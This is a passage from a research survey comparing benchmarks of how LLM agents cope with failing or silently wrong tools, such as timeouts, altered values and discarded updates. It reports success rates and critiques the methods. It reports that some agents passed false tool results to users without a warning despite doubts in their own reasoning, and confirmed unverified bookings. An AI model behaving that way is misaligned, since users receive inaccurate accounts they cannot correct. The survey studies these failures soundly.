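Zhu and colleagues describe recovery as getting steadily worse from tasks with one substitute to those with two routes to those with several branches. But tasks with several branches are longer, and models fail more of them even when every tool works. For explicit permanent faults, the drop from two routes to several branches disappears when results are measured as a share of the model's success rate without faults. DeepSeek keeps 51% of that rate on tasks with two routes and 57% on those with several branches, while Claude keeps 29% and 39%.

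### Tian and colleagues: faults that always leave a way through

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks with planned faults. Every faulty task has at least one route to the correct answer, so an agent can't pass by stopping. Each task was checked by software that ran its recovery route and by human reviewers.

There are five kinds of fault. Success rates, averaged over the twelve models, varied a lot between them:

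- Output drift, where the right value arrives in an unexpected form, such as with added units: 58%.
- Specification drift, where a tool no longer matches its documentation: 42%.
- Execution failure, such as a timeout: 33%.
- Cross-source conflict, where several tools return incomplete or inconsistent evidence: 32%.
- Invocation error, where software between the agent and the tool drops or changes part of the call: 26%.

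Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, a ByteDance model, came first with 51.3% overall, followed by GPT-5.4 with 45.3%. Of the five models also tested in ToolMaze, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 42.5%, GLM-5.1 42.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.0%, Qwen3.5 35B 37.2% and MiniMax M2.7 24.9%. DeepSeek, GLM and Claude rank in the same order as on ToolMaze's average with the standard prompt, but only 1.5 points separate them here, about the standard error of one score. Qwen and MiniMax swap places. In both studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no advantage when faults came without a warning, although it led ToolMaze's clean runs.

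Doubao may have ranked first partly because it never encountered some of the faults. It made only 0.77 calls for each tool that a task specified, so it must have left some tools uncalled. GPT-4o made 0.95 calls per tool and scored 35.9%. Tian and colleagues take this as evidence that good recovery doesn't depend on making more calls. But the same pattern could appear if a model sometimes reached the answer without calling the broken tool, and an overall success rate can't distinguish these explanations.

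Five models also attempted a sample of 200 tasks with the faults removed, and their success rates were 35 to 50 percentage points higher than with the faults. Tian and colleagues then gave the models a second chance at the tasks they had failed, with either a hint describing what was wrong with the tools or ten more rounds and no hint. The hint raised success by 25.5 to 35.5 points, and the extra rounds by only 3.5 to 11.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% with hints and 53.5% with extra rounds, and GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84.0% and 52.0%.

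This supports the ToolMaze finding that models can often recover once they are told what to look for. But the hint gives much more help than ToolMaze's general warning, because it identifies the problem and comes after an evaluator has established that the run failed. Its effect is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a developer could get from a better prompt.

Tian and colleagues also recorded what agents did right after their first error. Every model most often called the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases, and agents stopped immediately in fewer than 12% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models that more often switched to another tool. If it did the same in ToolMaze, that could explain its collapse on linear tasks, where there is no other tool and the agent only needs to repeat the call. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

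### Bench2Robust: adding faults to existing benchmarks

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds faults to tasks from other researchers' benchmarks, including τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests multi-step tool use. For each task, the software sets in advance whether the original route stays open, the agent must switch to another tool, or every route is blocked. The researchers used tasks with every route blocked only in training, because the original benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly.

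Unlike ToolMaze, this design adds random faults to the planned ones. Any call to an unblocked tool has a 40% chance of failing or returning corrupted data, with at most five of these random faults per task. The same tool can't have more than two in a row, so an agent that keeps trying will eventually get a good result.

Chen and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on ten sets of tasks. Faults lowered success in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points, and the one exception was within noise. The table gives success rates on BFCL and on one of the two largest sets, the 473 retail tasks with general requests.

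| Model | Retail, clean | Retail, faults | BFCL, clean | BFCL, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 71.0 | 61.3 | 81.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.7 | 58.8 | 59.5 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.0 | 54.1 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.2 | 49.1 | 39.5 | 19.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.7 | 43.8 | 77.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.0 | 41.9 | 26.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 71.9 | 25.2 | 31.5 | 13.5 |

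On the retail tasks, all seven clean scores are within seven points of each other, but the scores with faults range from 25.2% to 61.3%. This strongly supports ToolMaze's main result, that clean success poorly predicts success under faults. However, the two benchmarks give different results for models from the same maker. MiniMax M2.5 handled faults best on both sets of tasks, while its successor, M2.7, was the weakest of the five shared models in the study by Tian and colleagues, and its score fell 20 points with a retryable error in ToolMaze. The model versions, tasks and faults all differ, so it's impossible to say which of them explains the difference in results.

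The results by fault type also differ from ToolMaze's. Qwen3 4B passed 6.2% of tasks under server errors and 12.4% under timeouts, but 33.8% when a tool silently returned altered values. This is probably because an explicit error in Bench2Robust stops the call from doing anything, whereas a silent fault lets the call go through and changes only what the agent reads. If the agent doesn't need the altered value, the database still ends up correct. ToolMaze, however, corrupts the fields that later steps depend on. The damage from silent faults therefore depends heavily on which values the experimenter changes.

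Chen and colleagues also gave Qwen3 4B notes on recovery that listed substitute tools, rules such as retrying at least once, and estimates of how often earlier runs had recovered from each error. On 402 retail tasks held out from training, the notes raised the success rate under faults from 20.1% to 36.9%. Retraining the model with faults raised it to 26.4% without the notes and 40.8% with them. In these tests, the software updated the notes after each task based on whether the agent had succeeded, which a deployed system often wouldn't know. But when they kept the notes fixed, on a larger set that included the training tasks, the success rate still rose from 23.2% to 37.8%.

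### Does recovery improve with model size?

Zhu and colleagues argue that as models get larger, they improve much faster at ordinary tasks than at recovery. They fitted straight lines to the results of the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, with size on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.85 more points of clean success but only 4.88 more points of recovery rate. They conclude that recovery is a separate capability that may need its own training.

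Six models are very few for fitting a trend with size, and they come from four makers whose training methods differ. Comparing two models from the same maker removes some of those differences. Qwen3.5 397B is about eleven times the size of Qwen3.5 35B, so the fitted lines predict a gain of about 19 points in clean success and 5 in recovery. With the standard prompt, clean success rises only from 41.50% to 42.00%, and the average recovery rate from 29.5% to 29.6%. (Using the warning prompt's recovery rates and the second set of clean scores, the gains are 6.5 and 3.2 points.) Most of the slope in clean success must therefore come from differences between makers, mainly the high scores of GLM and DeepSeek.

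Bench2Robust also allows a comparison within one model family. From Qwen3 8B to Qwen3 235B, clean success on the retail tasks rises by 5.7 points, while success under faults rises by 16.9 points. The larger model keeps 81% of its clean success and the smaller one 63%, which is the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues would predict. On BFCL, though, clean success rises by 33.5 points and success under faults by 11.5, and the larger model keeps a smaller share (44% against 56%). Chen and colleagues decline to draw a scaling law from their results, and the results for ToolMaze's six models don't support one either.

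## Experiments on whether agents notice wrong results

Silent faults in ToolMaze make agents fail far more tasks than explicit faults do, but its success rates don't measure how often agents noticed the wrong values. Several research groups have therefore measured this separately. Their results depend heavily on whether anything the agent had seen contradicted the false value, and few of the experiments check this.

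### The faulty calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator's output. In the broken condition, the output had one wrong digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, the model might see 21, 205 or −25. The table shows the percentage of problems each model answered correctly.

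| Model | Best without calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 |

GPT-3.5 could solve most of these problems without the calculator, but it tended to copy the broken calculator's output. The table somewhat overstates the broken calculator's effect, because the first column uses each model's best prompt and the last column uses a plain one. With step-by-step reasoning and worked examples, GPT-3.5 reached 87% with the broken calculator, but Command-R reached only 11%.

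In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, and half the outputs were correct. GPT-3.5 judged 79% of them correctly and GPT-4 judged 92%. So GPT-3.5 could often recognise a wrong output when it had nothing else to do. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a one-sentence warning that the tool sometimes gives incorrect answers raised its accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81%.

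These models are now very old, but *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in newer ones. The study tested 14 models with web search, a program that runs code, and a second language model that summarises documents. It measured how often a model gave a tool's false answer to a question that it answers correctly without the tool. With believable errors, this happened 56.4% of the time for web search and 33.5% for running code. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they answered without search, but several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results.

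Some reliance on search results is sensible because facts change after a model's training ends, but the rate stayed above one half even for facts that never change. In a smaller web-search test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rates were 33% to 40%. Some models' written reasoning contained doubts about a result, and even the right answer, but their replies gave the user the false answer without a warning.

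A misleading tool can also be worse than no tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared correct search results, misleading ones and none at all on questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with correct results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 when every search returned text from the wrong pages. A single misleading result at the start did limited harm when later searches returned correct text. In that condition, Qwen2.5 7B, a small older model, scored 39.1, compared with 44.8 when all results were correct.

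### Noticing a fault in the middle of a task

Kraishan measured whether agents noticed wrong results during longer jobs, such as managing files, trading shares or booking travel. The 24 tasks came from the multi-turn part of BFCL. The experiment used three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate thoughts before it acts, and an ordinary model from the same family. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3.

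Each model attempted every task twice without a fault and twice with each of the four faults, for 240 runs per model. Another 480 runs tested an extra line in the prompt with the two Claude models, bringing the total to 1,920. Each faulted run was set up to have one fault, usually early in the task. Kraishan excluded the runs in which the fault never fired, which left 1,694.

To score whether an agent noticed a wrong result, another language model read one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next. Its input didn't include whether the run contained a fault. Its judgements matched a human's in 86% of the 92 runs that both scored.

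| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed the three explicit faults at almost the same rate, 91.3% overall, although each fault requires a different response. They evidently noticed the faults mainly because of the error message.

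Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the no-fault runs, in which the call had succeeded, so they would have flagged some of the silent faults by chance. If these unrelated complaints are just as common in faulted runs and independent of the fault, agents really noticed (0.588 − 0.268) ÷ (1 − 0.268), or 44%, of the silent faults. The same correction gives 88% for explicit faults, so the true gap between the two is probably wider than the raw gap.

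However, Kraishan didn't establish how many of the silent faults an agent could have noticed, so the 41% that agents missed include an unknown number that no agent could have caught.

### Noticing and recovery

When tools timed out, had renamed parameters or silently returned wrong values, recovery stayed within about four points of the 63.3% agreement between clean runs. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

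Kraishan attributes this to the loss of a capability that no retry can restore. But Kraishan also states that each fault fires once and that later calls behave normally, so a second call to the "missing" tool may well have worked. If so, many agents failed because they relied on an error message that was no longer true. By comparison, the renamed parameter affected the same sort of tool at the same median step, and recovery stayed at 59.2%. The error message's description of the agent's options may have affected recovery more than the interruption itself.

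The silent faults did little damage to the final state partly because the injection software altered only what the agent read, as in Bench2Robust. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reported a similar result with faults copied from real production incidents. False values spread through about one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed the task.

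Agents recovered about equally often whether they noticed a fault (55.6% of runs) or not (55.7%). But this comparison combines different types of fault, and silent faults are hard to notice but rarely change the final state. Within each fault type, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After Kraishan also accounted for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3, an effect that could be due to chance. Runs stopped after 15 tool calls, and 27% reached that limit, so some agents may have noticed the fault but run out of calls before they could fix it.

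### Do reasoning models notice less?

The table shows how each reasoning model differed from its ordinary partner on the same tasks and faults, in percentage points.

| Pair | Noticed the fault | Changed plan | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All three pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

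The reasoning models noticed wrong results less often and changed plan more often, but the difference in recovery could easily be due to chance. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3. For Claude, the difference in noticing depends on the analysis, and DeepSeek R1 often wrote its tool calls as plain text, which the harness didn't run. Kraishan suggests that extra deliberation helps a model think of another approach more than it helps the model check a result.

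Another possible explanation is that the score misses errors the agent noticed but didn't mention. It counts only what the agent wrote after the faulty result, and Kraishan acknowledges that an agent that noticed and said nothing is counted as not noticing. A reasoning model may well notice the error in its private reasoning and then make a better tool call. It would then score low on noticing and high on changing plan, as in the table.

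The results of Yang and colleagues give this some support, because Yang's team scored the final answer and not the commentary. Thinking reduced how often Qwen3 235B adopted a believable false result, from 75.7% to 57.7% for web search and from 37.9% to 19.2% for running code. The smaller Qwen3 also improved. The tasks were shorter, so the results don't refute Kraishan, but they make it hard to conclude that reasoning models are worse at spotting bad data.

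Kraishan also tried adding an instruction to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. The Claude pair noticed 60.6% of silent faults without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Sun and colleagues had gained far more from a single sentence, but their models had only one output to examine and no plan to keep track of. That difference can't fully explain the gap, since ToolMaze's warning also helped during long tasks. Unlike Kraishan's instruction, the ToolMaze prompt included a statement that tools may fail and guidance on what to do about it.

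### Whether the evidence arrived in time

Judging whether an agent trusted a tool too much requires knowing what else the agent had seen. SSCBench, built by He and colleagues, is designed around this question. They ran five models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, for a total of 1,191 runs with faults. For each of the 120 cases, the researchers first had to find a permitted series of calls that would reveal the false value before the agent needed it.

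For each run, the researchers then identified when the agent first used the affected fact, in a message or a later call, and when the conversation first contained enough information to contradict the false value. If the contradiction came first, the agent could have avoided the mistake. If it came later or never, the agent used the false value without having seen anything that disproved it.

In SSCBench's false update report, for example, a customer wants a different flight, and the injection software discards the change that the agent sends. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation, which still lists the old flight. Some agents check before they tell the customer that the flight has changed, some check afterwards, and some never check. The table gives the number of runs in which the contradiction appeared at each point.

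| Model | Runs | Before use | After use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Agents relied on the false report in 101 of these 141 runs. They saw the unchanged reservation in time in 57 runs, and relied on the report in only 17 of those. They relied on it in all 84 of the other runs, including 27 where they saw the reservation too late and 57 where they never saw it.

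This undermines the common explanation that agents trust tool outputs too much, which Zhu and colleagues give for ToolMaze's silent-fault results. If that means believing a tool despite evidence to the contrary, 84 of these 101 runs don't show it. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false report every time, but it never saw the contradicting evidence, so its 30 runs don't show how it would have weighed that evidence.

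Failing to look up a reservation after changing it is arguably also a kind of over-trust, since a lookup takes only one call and a false confirmation could leave a traveller without a seat. That's a fair criticism of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but failing to check and ignoring what a check shows need different remedies. A developer can have the harness look up every reservation after a change, but that won't help an agent that sees the old flight and ignores it.

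Whether agents check results also depends on small details of the interface. He and colleagues repeated the runs for four of the models after removing a cue that encouraged agents to look up the reservation again. Agents then looked it up in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and never in time. They relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76.

Among the runs with timely evidence, the models differed in how they used it. GPT-5.6 Luna relied on the false report in only one of its 29 such runs, while DeepSeek Flash did so in at least 13 of the 25 runs in which it had already seen the old flight. In 14 of the 17 runs where an agent relied on the report despite the evidence, the agent still endorsed the report at the end.

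Two of SSCBench's other faults give much stronger evidence than the discarded flight change that agents over-trust tool results, or at least read them inattentively. In some airline tasks, the software moved a reservation's return date to before the outbound flight. Both dates appeared in the same tool result, so agents could have noticed the contradiction from the start, but they used the impossible date in all 149 runs. In another set of tasks, the tool gave the wrong kind of payment method next to an identifier that revealed the right one, and agents used the wrong kind in 89 of 150 runs.

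A language model used as a judge may overestimate how often agents rely on false values. He et al. gave one such judge the record of each run and an explanation of what would contradict the fault. In 16 of the 20 faulted runs where the agent had not relied on the false value, the judge said that it had. The judge made this error in only 5 of 32 runs without a fault, so it seems to have mistaken the presence of a fault for the agent's reliance on it.

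### Starting every model from the same history

In SSCBench, the agents chose their own calls, so different models had different information when they met the same fault. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *Don't Blindly Trust It*) removed this difference by recording online-shopping workflows at a technology company and stopping each recording just after an important value appeared. Every model then took over from the same point, in one of three versions that contained the correct value, a plausible wrong one, or an explicit error.

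In one example, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. The profile tool should return "local sports" as the user's interest but returns "blockchain". The agent gets the right answer if it calls the tool again, as it does for every other fault in the test.

Across ten models and 167 such points, success ranged from 72% to 83% with the correct value, from 51% to 56% after an explicit error, and from 28% to 40% with a silent wrong value. Claude Opus 4.8 coped best with the silent faults, at 40%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 36%. They also noticed the most, but their rates were only 34% and 28%. (To count as noticing, an agent had to identify the problem and do something about it, so these rates aren't directly comparable with Kraishan's.)

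Agents often failed even after noticing a wrong value. Among the runs in which an agent noticed, 66% succeeded if it called the tool again and 39% if it didn't. Some agents got usable evidence and then made a new mistake. One reconstructed the right timestamps and used them in its next call, but then invented its own definition of the relevant period and picked the wrong comment. Zhang and colleagues also told three models to consider before each step whether a tool result was reliable. All three noticed more wrong results and repeated more calls, but their success rates rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all.

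In RITE, an agent can always check a value, but it may have no reason to. Zhang and colleagues left out stale values because nothing the agent sees would reveal them, yet a believable wrong category can be almost as hard to detect. An agent could catch such errors by calling every tool twice, but few operators would want to pay for that. The low noticing rates for silent faults are therefore partly due to the difficulty of the test. That difficulty doesn't explain the results for explicit faults, where success fell by roughly 15 to 30 points even though the error was visible and a second call would have fixed it.

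### Broken calls and bad data

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compared a wider range of faults on the same set of agents. Its software records a clean run, then replays it with one tool result changed. Forty of its scenarios contain execution faults: timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and changed field names. Another forty contain data-quality faults: stale values, contradictory values, answers to the wrong question, and empty results with no error. To pass, an agent usually has to point out the problem instead of presenting the result as sound.

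| Agent | Execution faults passed (of 40) | Data-quality faults passed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain tool calling | 40 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reason-then-act harness | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 |

Overall, the agents passed 92% of the execution scenarios and 48% of the data-quality ones. This gap is larger than the one Kraishan found, although most of these models are older and each type of fault has only ten scenarios. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and treat the gap as a hypothesis.

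Some of these faults were plainly detectable from the tool result, without another call. In one scenario, the user asks for the most recent figure for India's population. The altered tool result gives 1.21 billion and includes a field showing that the figure dates from 2011. Both Gemini agents and Llama presented it as current. DeepSeek identified it as an old census figure and added a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion, and GPT-4.1 mini also gave a 2024 figure.

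Mazumder and Lia then added automatic retries to Llama's harness. Llama went from passing 3 of 10 timeout scenarios to passing all 10, while its score on stale data went from 4 to 3. The harness could retry when an answer was missing, but it had no check for stale answers. Retries also raised the score for refused permissions from 3 to 10, although a real refusal would block the retry too. The retry succeeded in these tests because the testing software alters only one call, specified by its number.

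### When the surprising result is correct

An agent could do well on most of these tests by rejecting any result that looks odd. That would be a bad policy in practice, because people give agents tools to get information the model doesn't have. When Sun and colleagues warned their models about the calculator, the smaller ones began to reject many correct outputs.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for the opposite mistake, trusting memory over a correct tool result. In 750 single-turn tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, the tool returns a value that differs from what the model probably remembers. For example, a share-price tool returns $247.83 when the model would probably remember about $180 from its training data. The test treats the tool's value as correct, so the agent fails if it answers with the remembered price.

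Most of the 19 models rarely ignored the tool's result, with rates of 0.7% for Qwen3.6 27B, 1.7% for Grok 4.3, 4.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, at 30.4%. Models much more often failed to call the tool at all, in 12% to 29% of tasks. Finance had the most ignored results, perhaps because models have strongly memorized share prices and company values. The breakdown by subject relies on exact matching of the answer, which sometimes marks a correct paraphrase as a failure.

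The prompt strongly affects these results. For finance, it tells the model to treat the tool's result as the truth, even when it is surprising, and to report it before raising any doubts. The low rates show that models follow this instruction, but not how they would treat a surprising price without it.

GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash were tested both here and in the web-search test by Yang and colleagues. They ignored a correct but surprising result in 3% to 5% of Soni's tasks, and they adopted 61% to 72% of the believable false results from web search. The tasks and prompts differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest these models mostly accept the tool's result whether it is right or wrong. An agent usually needs a second source to tell whether the $247.83 price is real, and none of Soni's single-turn tasks lets it consult one after seeing the price.

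## Stress tests with random faults

Live services can fail at any step, so some researchers give every tool call the same probability of failing. They repeat the test at several probabilities to see how quickly the success rate falls as faults become more common. In the flight-booking task, which takes six calls, a 10% fault rate would disrupt 47% of runs and a 30% rate would disrupt 88%.

Random faults take little work to set up because nobody has to map the valid routes through each task. They also occur at awkward moments that a test designer might not think of. But luck affects comparisons between models, and an agent that makes more calls encounters more faults. If a cautious agent doubled its calls from six to twelve by checking everything, a 10% fault rate per call would disrupt 72% of its runs. Reusing the same random numbers for every model doesn't solve this, since the models soon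 make different calls.

### Faults combined with reworded instructions

In ReliabilityBench, Gupta varies the fault rate, the wording of the task and the number of repeats that must all succeed. The results form a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), where k is the number of repeats, ε the amount of rewording and λ the fault setting. Each point on the surface is a pass^k score. For example, R(2, 0.2, 0.2) is the chance that two runs both succeed with medium rewording and medium faults. Light rewording swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements. Medium rewording adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through.

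Gupta measured only a small part of this surface, with 20 tasks, two repeats, and fault settings of 0 and 0.2. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now very old. At the 0.2 setting, 17.5% of calls fail. Half of these faults are timeouts and rate limits, and the other half return truncated, reformatted or stale data. Gupta classes reformatted and stale data as unrecoverable, but the published algorithm samples faults separately for each call, so a second call would usually work.

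Faults reduced Gemini's success by 7.5% in a ReAct harness, where the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and by 10.0% in a Reflexion harness, which also has the model review its failures. Gupta concludes that simpler designs cope better with faults. However, each harness had only 120 runs per fault setting, so the difference is about three runs and could be due to chance. ReAct also had a higher recovery rate (81%, versus 67% for Reflexion), but with about 50 faults each, that gap could be due to chance too.

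A separate test used one type of fault at a time. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts and 75 of 80 with rate limits. When they hit rate limits, they sometimes gave up instead of retrying. The numbers are small, but GPT-4o mini also did this in AgentFaultBench.

Rewording lowered the success rate about as much as faults did. Gemini succeeded in 96.88% of runs with the original wording and 88.12% with medium rewording, and Gupta reports 84.0% for medium rewording and faults together. Gupta also gives 96.88% as the success rate with neither rewording nor faults. That can't be right, because that condition had 80 runs and no whole number of successes in 80 gives this percentage. The figure equals 155 successes in 160 runs, which is the number of runs with and without faults combined. If it comes from those combined runs, faults caused at most five failures in 80 runs when the wording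 was unchanged.

### Higher fault rates and longer tasks

ReliabilityBench's tasks took only two to five calls on average. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on much longer tasks, in which an agent fills the gaps in a timetable. Each gap has 25 candidates, and the finished timetable has to satisfy overall limits, such as a maximum total price. The researchers make a task longer by adding gaps and harder by adding decoy candidates, which fit a gap but break an overall limit.

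For the fault test, Yang and colleagues rejected 0%, 10% or 30% of tool calls at random. They tested only Qwen3.5 122B, on course timetables, where it scored 81.5% in the main experiment. Success fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, with the largest drops on tasks with the most gaps and decoys. The results are presented as heatmaps, without overall success rates. Each of the 54 course tasks has a different combination of gaps and decoys, so each square of a heatmap is based on a single task.

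Success on long tasks will fall steeply as the fault rate rises, even if the agent recovers very well. This model took 156 steps per task on average. If each step is a call and the agent recovers from 99% of faults, then by the formula for independent faults it would lose 14% of its normal successes at a 10% fault rate and 37% at a 30% rate. Retrying would also use up some of the agent's limited queries for each gap if rejected queries count towards the limit.

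Success doesn't always fall as the fault rate rises. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested assistants that offer help without being asked, using failure rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. A Claude model still succeeded 40–45% of the time when 40% of its tool calls failed. A Llama model's success rate fell from 20% to 8%, and a Qwen model's stayed at 18–20%.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, tests agents on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps and 101 tools. Besides making calls fail at random, its noise setting changes the tools' signatures (the arguments they accept) and adds irrelevant events such as spam emails. *ARE* (2025), the original paper on the platform, gives defaults of a 10% failure rate and ten random events per minute. Every model attempts each of the noise setting's 160 scenarios three times in the same harness.

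This is closer to real use than rejected calls alone, but a low noise score doesn't identify which disruption caused the failures. In the *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, irrelevant notifications alone noticeably reduced the success of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5. Gaia2's clock also keeps running while the model generates output, so an agent may handle a failed call correctly and still miss a deadline.

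### Disturbances at each stage of a call

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) varies the severity of a disturbance instead of its frequency. Every task in a disturbed condition has one light, medium or heavy disturbance. It affects one of four things: the tool's name or description, the user's request, the tool's output, or the runtime feedback (messages about whether the call worked). Each task needs a single tool call.

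The benchmark has 15,456 test instances across seven models, including 1,344 clean ones. Average success fell from 97.9% on clean tasks to 86.9% with light disturbances, 72.4% with medium ones and 49.1% with heavy ones. The table gives success rates in percent, with the three severities averaged.

| Model | Clean | Tool description | User's request | Tool output | Runtime feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
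| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0 | 92.6 | 80.9 | 51.2 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 50.3 | 70.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 100.0 | 93.1 | 80.2 | 38.0 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 90.0 | 74.8 | 48.1 | 63.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.7 | 95.8 | 78.3 | 31.9 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 64.8 |

All seven models did worst when the tool's output was disturbed. The hardest variant removed evidence from the output but still required the original answer, and models succeeded in 14.2% of these cases. Some of the cases were impossible, though. A human reviewer judged that the answer was at least partly recoverable in 20 of 20 light cases, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 heavy ones. Zheng and colleagues argue that unrecoverable tasks don't explain the failures, but that is hard to defend for the heavy cases.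 When the answer can't be recovered, a good agent would report that the evidence was missing, and the benchmark would mark that response wrong.

The runtime scores also need careful interpretation, because the model can't retry the call. It has to state whether the call worked, whether a retry makes sense, what kind of failure occurred and what the final result is. Models correctly judged whether to retry in 94.9% of cases but identified the final result correctly in only 73.8%. Some of these mistakes might disappear in a test that let the model make the call again.

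Zheng and colleagues also combined pairs of disturbances. At medium severity, the average success rate was 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the harder disturbance of each pair alone. At heavy severity, it was 20.0%, compared with 29.2%. They take this as evidence that disturbances interact, but two unrelated disturbances should also do more damage than one. As a rough check, multiplying the average success rates for the two separate disturbances gives about 55% at medium severity and 21% at heavy severity. This suggests that the disturbances made each other worse only at medium severity.

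### The near-perfect scores in the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University reported much more favourable results. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, running code and reading files. The researchers used the same score to measure robustness to faults and to reworded instructions: the ratio of the success rate with the disturbance to the success rate without it, capped at a maximum value.

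Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, averages the results over the two benchmarks. On average, the models kept 97% of their clean success under faults and 86% when the instructions were reworded. The fault ratios range from 0.81 to 1.00, and 12 of the 15 are at least 0.95. The rewording ratios range from 0.76 to 0.96. In their *Key Findings*, the researchers conclude that agents handle "genuine technical failures gracefully" but remain vulnerable to superficial changes in wording.

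GPT-5.2 is the one large exception. Its fault ratio on GAIA was 0.62, while every other model scored at least 0.95, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page lists a perfect 1.000 for the model on τ-bench. So a model's fault ratio on one set of tasks may not carry over to another, even at the same fault rate.

An agent can also have a perfect ratio and still fail most of its tasks. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.5* pages both list a fault ratio of 1.000 on τ-bench, but Claude 3 Haiku completed 20.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 79.5%.

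An older set of results, Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA*, shows more variation. Five of its 12 agents had fault ratios below 0.95, and the lowest was 0.77. These results apparently predate several repairs to the GAIA harness. Before the repairs, some agents could look up the answers, and a missing software component made them fail every task with an Excel file. The final version also added newer models, so it isn't clear whether the repairs or the models raised the scores.

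### Why the results conflict

The Princeton tests and ToolMaze differ in how often a fault reaches the model and in what the model can do about it, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In ToolMaze, a single error that a retry would fix cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 77% to 49%.

| Test | How often a fault reaches the model | What the model sees | Does calling again help? |
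|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench | 17.5% of calls | Half errors, half altered data | Yes, about 82% of the time |
| AgentCE-Bench | 10% or 30% of calls | A rejected call | Yes, 70–90% of the time |
| ToolRobustBench | Once in every disturbed task | Depends on the stage | The model can't call again |
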